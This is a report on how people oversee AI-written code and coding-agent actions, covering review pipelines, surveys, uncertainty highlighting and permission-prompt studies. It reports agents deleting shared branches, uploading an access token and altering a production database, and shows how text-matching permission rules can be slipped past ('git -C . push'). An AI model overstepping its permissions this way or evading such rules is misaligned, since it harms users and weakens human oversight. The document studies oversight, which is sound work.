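# Human Review and AI Explanations in Software Development Tools

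## How AI-written code reaches users and where people check it

In code review, developers read a colleague's change to a program before it takes effect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to formal inspection meetings with assigned roles. Modern review happens online. The author posts a change, reviewers comment on individual lines, the author revises, and someone accepts or rejects the result.

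Until recently, people wrote nearly all the code under review. That has changed quickly at some companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Companies still rely on people to catch problems in this code. How well people can do that depends on at what stage they review it and what information they have.

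### From request to release

An online shop might advertise free shipping on orders of $50 or more but charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50, because its code checks whether the total is "more than 50" instead of "50 or more".

An engineer can get the fix from an AI tool in two ways. With a completion tool, she starts typing in the file and the tool proposes the rest of the line. She can stop the change by rejecting this proposal, which is called a suggestion. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and opens pull requests over many steps. She describes the bug to it in a sentence, and it finds the line, changes it and runs the tests. Depending on its settings, the agent shows a permission prompt before some actions and waits until she allows or refuses that one action. She can also end the session.

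Either way, the result is a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. (At Meta, "diff" also means the change itself.) Here, the diff might replace one line and add a test for a $50 order. The engineer can read the diff and discard it before any colleague sees it. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most review now happens at this early stage. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags common mistakes), and a second agent reviews the diff without the history of the session that produced it.

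Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the diff into the team's shared codebase. Developers at Meta attach a description and a test plan (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Servers then build the program and run its automatic tests, a step called continuous integration (CI). On the Claude Code team, a failed check blocks the merge without anyone having to decide, and so do open findings from two AI reviews, one for bugs and one for security. An agent on that team also commonly handles follow-up such as failed CI runs, reviewers' comments and merge conflicts (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

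Traditionally, a human reviewer comes next. A colleague reads the diff and can reject it or ask for changes. In the shipping case, the reviewer might ask whether the $50 is counted before or after a discount code, which tests will check only if someone thought of it earlier. Review is the best-known place for a person to stop a change, but some companies are making it optional. The Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a pull request needs zero, one or two people to approve it, though some parts of the code always need human approval. Meta automatically merges some low-risk diffs without human review.

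Sometimes the only person who reviews agent-written code is the developer who invoked the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was true of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a public host for shared code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

After approval, the change enters a merge queue, which repeats the checks against the latest version of the code because someone else's change may have been merged in the meantime. Merging does not immediately release the code to users. The Claude Code team puts a change behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off, and lets Anthropic's employees run it before releasing it to everyone in stages. Meta also releases gradually, starting with a "canary", a small deployment that exposes problems early. The change's author and the engineer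 on call monitor the release, and they can turn off the flag or revert (undo) the merge. This is the last chance for a person to stop the change, and some users may already have been affected by then, for example by paying the wrong amount.

### What review is for, and how to score it

According to Wang, code review serves to find and fix problems before they ship and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. Researchers usually list more purposes, such as onboarding and shared ownership, but most of them fit under one of these two. The difference matters once machines do some of the reading, because an automatic test can find a fault but can't make a colleague familiar with the code being shipped.

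One engineer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and was therefore reluctant to let a review agent run unattended. Anthropic appears less worried about losing that understanding. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the company claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase. It is unclear whether developers elsewhere are losing their understanding of the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review interactions feel less like mentoring than they did before AI-assisted writing, and 19% disagreed. But respondents split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, which is not a significant difference.

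Fault-finding is easier to score. A change is right or wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 changes, 10 of them wrong:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right change** (90) | 81 correct approvals | 9 false alarms |
| **Wrong change** (10) | 4 misses | 6 catches |

The catch rate is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer stops, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of right changes that the reviewer stops, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The same definitions apply to an automatic reviewer, and to a person answering permission prompts, who reviews actions instead of changes.

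The approval rate, which is 85% here, counts right and wrong changes together. A reviewer who rejected 15 changes at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, one or two of the ten wrong ones.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. If an agent wrote all 100 changes, the four misses are cases of overreliance, whether the reviewers trusted the agent too much or were just tired. In a real project, nobody knows in advance which row a change belongs in, so companies count reverts and production incidents, which reveal only some of the misses and do so late. Experimenters can instead plant known errors, called seeded faults, in a review task and count how many the reviewers find.

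### Why the checks are under strain

For years, code review kept up with code writing because experienced engineers could read a diff faster than their junior colleagues could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a "happy accident". AI tools removed that advantage in stages. With the first of these, completion tools, a person still placed every piece of code. Anthropic reports that in 2025 Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and that in 2026 its models began to work on their own for longer stretches. Lines merged per engineer per day at the company were flat from 2021 through 2024, began to rise with the 2025 change, and rose faster after the 2026 change.

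Some tools, such as Meta's routine maintenance agent RACER, run whole tasks. RACER picks up an assigned job such as removing dead code, writes the change in an isolated environment, runs verification steps, submits the diff, and revises it when a reviewer comments. When Adams and colleagues studied it, RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. The reviewer of such a diff judges a finished piece of work rather than a few suggested lines in code she is already working on.

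There is also much more code to review. At Meta, the number of significant lines in each diff that a person lands grew by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer per month grew by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of that increase to agents. If both growth rates held for the same diffs, each developer would be submitting roughly three times as many lines as a year before, though the study does not give that total. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

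The rise at Anthropic is steeper. In an account of its new source control system, Anthropic (2026) reports an average of around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure seems to be a peak rather than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. From the May average to the early September level, the number of daily changes grew nearly sevenfold in three or four months, rather than twelvefold.

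Most software teams are unlike these companies, which build AI models. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 400 engineers for its 2026 report on AI-driven software releases and found that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. That figure is probably out of date, but it is a useful check on the labs' numbers. Smaller companies can also come under pressure. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays roughly doubled at the company, which sells software for monitoring other software.

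*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a later LeadDev survey on code review. It drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. The headline result, that 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery, suits the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Half said that pull requests opened per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. More respondents thought review cycles had slowed (38%) than sped up (25%).

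In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, but only 26% were very confident that they understood such changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, according to 68% of respondents, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 22% said their organizations track the defects that reach production, so most of the others would struggle to estimate what share of defects their reviews miss.

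Newman and colleagues found much the same pressure as the sponsored survey, which covered only a few hundred people and would be thin evidence alone. They surveyed a random sample of developers at one large multinational software company and received 2,590 responses. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing began, according to 56% of respondents, while 22% said it had become easier. At least half the time, 47% encountered a change that was too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they did not review as thoroughly as they wanted. The response rate was 9%, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and has no obvious interest in this result.

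These figures make it likely that reviewers miss more, because each has more to read, but none of them measures the share of problems reviewers catch. Studies disagree on whether scrutiny of agent-written code is falling over time.

### Three things called explanation

A reviewer with less time per line will rely more on whatever accompanies the change. People use the word "explanation" for several quite different things, and the shipping fix could come with all of them.

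An explanation of a code change can contain three kinds of information. The first is what the code does, for example that orders of $50 or more now ship free. The reviewer can check this against the diff. The second is why the code was written that way, for example that the shop's published terms read "from $50" and that the sales team wanted the threshold to apply before discounts. The reviewer cannot confirm this from the diff and has to ask whoever requested the change or find it in writing. The third is evidence that the code works, such as a test with an order of exactly $50 that failed before the change and passes after it. The reviewer can run this test again.

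Any of these can be right while another is wrong. The code may match its summary and pass its test but still apply a discount rule that nobody at the shop wanted. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the code does or what produced the output. An agent that wrote the code can also give a plausible reason for a line even if that reason played no part in producing the line.

Newman and colleagues asked developers who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing what had changed since. Pull request descriptions that lack needed context had become less common according to 47% of respondents, and more common according to 20%. For authors who could not explain or justify a change, 49% said they had become more common and 26% said less common. One interviewee gave a typical reply from such an author: "AI just did this and I left it like that." Respondents split evenly on whether missing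 evidence of testing had become more or less common, with 34% giving each answer, although 40% of reviewers run into the problem at least half the time. Descriptions seem to have improved while authors have become less able to defend their changes, which is roughly what one would expect if an agent writes both the code and the description.

Kerner reports that 58% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. For the shipping fix, that check is useful only if one of the tests places an order for exactly $50.

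## Accepting or rejecting suggested code

### What a keystroke accepts

An engineer who fixes the free-shipping rule with a completion tool sees its proposal as grey text at her cursor. In most editors, Tab inserts the whole proposal, whether a single comparison or thirty lines, and Escape or further typing dismisses it. Some editors also have a shortcut that accepts only the next word or line, so she could take the first half of the condition and type the comparison herself. Otherwise, she accepts the whole proposal and edits it afterwards.

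Developers also receive suggested code later, when a pull request is reviewed. A reviewer who comments on a line can attach replacement code, and the platform shows the old and new lines together. On GitHub, one click applies the whole replacement, so anyone who wants only part of it has to make the edit by hand. If an AI reviewer wrote the suggestion, the person who clicks may be the first human to read it. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) sorts these suggestions into style changes, improvements, fixes and documentation. Improvements were the most common. Pull requests that used suggestions merged more often but took significantly longer to resolve, and the code did not become less complex.

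In both cases the person has to work out alone whether the code does what she wants. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example much like the shipping bug. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a short program that rotates the digits of a number, and the only mistake was a ">=" on the third line. Nothing on the screen would have marked that symbol as doubtful. According to *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), users receive low-confidence completions as readily as high-confidence ones.

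Many people check AI-written code by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each about one task done with an AI tool. Researchers reported running the code in 53% of the accounts, using automated tests in 3%, and having another person review the code in 2%. Professional software teams probably test more. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with which checks they reported. It was more closely linked to their trust in the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it.

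### Complex code and wrong revisions

Singh and colleagues (2026) tested one-click revisions in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and had to accept or reject a proposed revision. The code had low or high complexity, a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and the revision was either correct or incorrect.

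The researchers knew which revisions were correct, so they could separate two kinds of mistake. They call accepting an incorrect revision (a miss) "over-compliance" and rejecting a correct one (a false alarm) "under-compliance". Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label affected participants' decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

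The researchers had predicted the effect of complexity, reasoning that complex code increases mental load and uncertainty, so reviewers fall back on rules of thumb and accept the suggested answer. The result fits that explanation, but errors may also be harder to spot in complex code, even for reviewers who are trying just as hard. Either way, a one-click revision is riskiest in complex code, where reviewers are most likely to want help.

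The lack of a detected effect from the label is harder to interpret. Only participants who saw an incorrect revision could wrongly accept it. If half of the participants saw one, and they were split evenly between the labels, the comparison includes about 96 people per label. With that many people, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points but could easily have missed a smaller one.

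### Whether it helps to know that an AI wrote the code

Smaller experiments did find effects of provenance, meaning information on who or what wrote the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code written by the completion tool GitHub Copilot. The half who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs. The other half fixed 44.6%, and 11 of those 14 had not realized that an AI wrote it.

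The informed group also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the material (254 seconds per task against 207). They seemed to trace through the code more often, though that difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly interprets the study as showing that the label led people to search and verify more, but did not itself verify anything.

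In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students in a brain scanner judged small pull requests, with 25 seconds for each. The same pull request carried different labels for different students. The students accepted 78.0% of those labeled as written by a machine, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's. With around 1,700 decisions in total, the gap between the machine and the man is too small to distinguish from chance. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) also found that reviewers behaved differently depending on a patch's stated origin.

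These results conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a difference as small as the one Huang and colleagues found, so the main result left to explain is the label's 13-percentage-point benefit for Tang and colleagues' participants. One likely reason is that all the code in their tasks contained bugs, so extra suspicion could only help and could not lead them to reject correct code. Participants also had 20 minutes per task and could run the code, so those who became more careful because of the label could investigate further. Someone deciding on a single revision has fewer ways to act on the same suspicion. Chance may also explain part of the 13-point difference, since each group had only 14 people (p = 0.04).

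The "machine" label may also have changed meaning since 2020, when it referred to an automatic repair tool that predated language models. By 2026, many developers may assume that AI helped write any code they see, however it is labeled.

Developers report trusting AI-written code less. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If some uncertainty remained, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-written pull request, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one. These are self-reports, and Singh and colleagues found no matching difference in behavior. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI use. There may be good reasons for that, but I don't expect disclosure alone to make reviewers catch many more errors.

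### Highlighting doubtful code

A label applies to a whole piece of code. Highlighting is meant to be more useful by coloring the parts most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines possible misspellings.

The simplest way to highlight suggested code for review uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A tool can keep the probability of each chosen token and color the tokens whose probability is below some threshold.

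However, this probability measures how predictable a token is, not whether the program is right. A new variable could reasonably be called "total", "sum" or "amount", so each name gets a low probability although all are fine. The ">" in the shipping rule might get a high probability because such comparisons are common, even though the shop's terms require ">=".

The alternative is to train a second model, an "edit model", to predict which tokens a programmer will change. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared the two approaches using code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. For each of three small tasks, they first had six programmers correct Codex's answer. A token's edit probability was the fraction of those six who changed it. In one version, the researchers colored tokens that at least four of the six had changed. In the other,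 they colored tokens that Codex had generated with a probability below 0.694, which they chose so that both versions colored about the same amount of text, just over 200 characters.

Thirty other programmers then did the three tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had ten minutes per task.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
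| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlights from the edit model made participants significantly faster than highlights from generation probabilities, but the speedup over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed look large but were not statistically significant. The clearest effect was on where participants made edits. They changed 65% of the tokens the edit model picked out when those tokens were highlighted, and 47% when they were not. For tokens with a low generation probability, highlighting made almost no difference (26% with highlighting, 23% without).

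This was close to a best case for the edit model, since it "predicted" edits to code that other people had already corrected, while a real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Some participants may also have relied too much on the highlights. In one task, the edit model highlighted a single stray "0", and deleting it was enough to pass the tests but left an unusual case broken. About as many people made this mistake without the highlight, but those who had it submitted their faulty answer sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes for those with no highlights. Each group had only two or three people, so this difference is only a reason for further study.

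Codex is long obsolete, and newer work aims to give programmers calibrated confidence scores. With calibrated scores, for example, about 30% of the lines given a 30% chance of needing an edit do need one. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o write programs for 1,775 problems that came with tests, and 46% of the programs passed. For the failures, they asked stronger models for the smallest patch that would pass, and labeled the patched lines as needing an edit. They then trained a probe, a small add-on that uses a language model's internal state to estimate the probability that each line needs an edit. That language model can be much smaller than the one that wrote the code.

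To score the probabilities, they used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the line needed an edit and 0 if it did not. A lazy forecaster who knows that 10% of lines need edits can give every line 10% and score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. That forecast is perfectly calibrated and tells a reviewer nothing about where to look. The Brier skill score therefore measures the improvement over it:

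skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ lazy forecaster's Brier score)

Skill ranges from 0 for the baseline forecast to 1 for a perfect one. The probes reached about 0.2 for lines, which in this example would lower the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.072. Their predictions are informative, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted lines would still miss many errors. The experiments scored the probabilities but did not test whether they help programmers make better decisions.

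Results for whole programs are less encouraging. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty on code from four open models. Depending on the model and the set of problems, the best measure rated a randomly chosen failing program as more uncertain than a randomly chosen passing one between 60% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No single measure was best throughout. In one example, a correct program compared every pair of elements in a list and a faulty one compared only neighbors, yet the model's average confidence was similar for both. Calibrating the scores afterwards made the probabilities more accurate, but they were little more informative than the overall pass rate.

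The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models behind today's coding agents. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025), however, cites an earlier study that found highly uncertain tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong. Both findings can be true, because uncertain tokens may be wrong more often on average while many programs still fail at a token the model predicted with near certainty. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found signs that a model's internal state contains information about correctness that its output probabilities lack, which may be why probes do better.

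Showing alternatives might help more than showing a number. *TokenScope* (Fard, 2026) presents a research tool that displays each token's uncertainty and other tokens the model could have produced. If the engineer saw ">=" listed as a close alternative to ">", she would know to ask what happens at exactly $50, though she could not get the answer from the probabilities.

### Making acceptance slower

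Deliberate friction makes suggested code harder to accept, whereas highlighting leaves the accept key as easy to press as before. To add friction, a tool might disable the key for a few seconds, display a question first, or hide its suggestion until the programmer has written down what she expects the code to do.

Most of the evidence comes from outside programming. O'Brien and colleagues summarize experiments in which people had to engage with a task before seeing an AI decision aid's answer, which reduced overreliance but took more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a similar trade-off in handwriting recognition, where highlighting likely errors slowed users down and lowered their error rate. It is unclear how large either effect would be for code, where a suggestion can run to many lines and the programmer can test it.

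A five-second pause on each of 200 suggestions a day would add up to about 17 minutes. People use completion tools largely to save time, so many of them would switch the pause off. If a question appeared with every suggestion, people would probably also start answering it by reflex, as they often do with permission prompts.

It would make more sense to add friction only where people make the most mistakes. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that this is in complex code, and they recommend review systems that make complexity visible and encourage more deliberate evaluation of that code. The content of the question probably matters too. An engineer can dismiss "Are you sure?" in a second, but has to check the condition to answer "What should an order of exactly $50 pay?" To ask that second question, a tool has to identify which line is doubtful, so useful friction depends on the same predictions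 as highlighting.

### What an acceptance rate measures

Companies can easily count how many of a tool's suggestions developers accept. This acceptance rate is a reasonable sign of whether developers find the tool useful, but a poor measure of how well they review its suggestions.

A rising acceptance rate could mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped reading its suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them right, and a tired developer accepts those 70 and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. A better tool then gets 85 out of 100 right, and a careful developer accepts exactly those. The acceptance rate is 85% in both cases, but the tired developer's miss rate is 50% and the careful one's is zero.

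The acceptance rate also doesn't measure what developers do with code after accepting it. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study deleted large parts of Copilot's code and rewrote them. A developer who accepts a suggestion as a starting point and replaces most of it counts the same as one who ships it unread.

Some evidence suggests that acceptance depends more on whether code looks plausible than on whether it is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in earlier research, generation probabilities predicted which suggestions programmers would accept. In their own experiment, the same kind of probability did not help programmers find errors. They also warn against treating heavy use of AI-written code as a sign of good performance, because code models are prone to simple bugs and a system tuned to increase that use might produce more of them. To measure how well its developers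 review suggestions, a company has to know which suggestions were wrong, for example by seeding faults like Singh and colleagues' incorrect revisions.

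## Asking a person before each agent action

To fix the free-shipping rule, a coding agent may search the code, edit a file, install a package and run the tests. Some of these actions can do harm that never shows up in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log in which agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared codebase after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database.

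A permission prompt lets a person refuse a dangerous action before it happens. This only helps if the person notices the danger, and the largest measurement so far suggests that people seldom do.

### What the prompt shows

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine how often the agent asks for approval. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. Commands that only read, such as those that list a folder or search files for a word, run without approval.

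Before the agent tests the shipping fix, the engineer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and a question asking whether to proceed. She can allow this one command, allow it along with all later commands that begin the same way, allow it and switch to automatic checking, or refuse. If she adds a comment to a refusal, the agent treats it as her reason and continues working. Without a comment, it stops.

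The prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 31 involved a prompt with too little information. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

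### Rules and modes that remove prompts

If the engineer chooses "don't ask again" for the test command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every future session in that project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. She can also write her own rules to allow an action, deny it, or make Claude Code ask every time. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

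Rules for shell commands match the text of the command, which makes them easy to get wrong. A ban on commands beginning with "git push" does not stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing. An allow rule can also cover far more than its author intended. Someone tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command beginning with "python", but the agent can then write and run a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

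Claude Code users can remove many prompts at once by changing the mode. One mode lets the agent edit files in the project without asking. Bypass permissions mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the others, so new users see far fewer prompts unless they switch to Manual mode.

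Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

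### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%.

Many actions run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had handwritten an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which have nearly the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule, so the share of active users with such a broad rule could be about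 48% or about 24%.

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but an approval rate alone does not show it. If 30 of 1,000 requested actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer and someone who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%.

If only three of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7%. An approval rate of 97% would then mean that people were refusing safe actions, either too often or for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of plan. Users reject plans 39% of the time, but this does not necessarily mean they review actions less carefully, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run tests.

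Developers' own accounts suggest that their attention to permission requests varies a lot. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Careful reading was the most common answer, at 47.7%, while 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would be a sensible way to focus their attention if they do it reliably.

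People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. The difference was not statistically significant.

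Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people review actions more closely. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

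### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous actions people stop, Anthropic planted a fault in Claude Code's permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and answer these prompts. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

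The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither stopped.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
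| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Based on the table, a person and the classifier would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could block a command. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raises the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points but requires them to answer every prompt.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it stopped. At their already low overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall rate suggests.

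Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with habituation, a decline in attention after many similar and mostly harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the timing was not random, those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

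Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Spacing out the prompts would help only with the habit.

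### How far to trust the result

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped a folder. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers protecting their own code would probably stop more than the testers' 13.6%.

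Even at three times the testers' catch rate, though, they would stop about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half the share the classifier stopped. In other ways, the task was probably easier than real work, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous.

It is also unclear how closely the testers resemble the people who use Claude Code. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Someone who tests apps for a living may not recognize a destructive shell command.

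Anthropic makes the product, designed the study and published it in the announcement of a new default that the result supports. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, so miscounting is less of a worry. The choice of commands matters more, because a different set could have been harder for the classifier or easier for people. The article does not describe the commands in enough detail to judge this. It also does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the unsafe commands.

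The study also tested only one kind of mistake, a command that was clearly dangerous even without context. Many of the incidents in Anthropic's log depended on what the user had meant. Deleting old branches is fine if the engineer asked for it, and she knows better than any classifier whether she did. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The experiment measured how typical testers behave, and a careful expert could do much better.

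A different experiment found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

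Several differences could explain the gap. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so participants didn't have to interpret a command. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas a developer may approve dozens of harmless commands in a row. The simulated overreach was also milder, and some participants may have welcomed it. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about their trip only 21% of the time. Yan's result suggests that the low catch rate comes partly from how coding agents ask for approval, though it does not overturn Anthropic's result.

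Letting people set rules in advance did not help. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of the overreach.

### Watching and interrupting instead

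A person can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which experienced users seem to prefer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when approving each action was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

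More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now monitor its work instead of approving each step. It also names other possible causes, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more human input.

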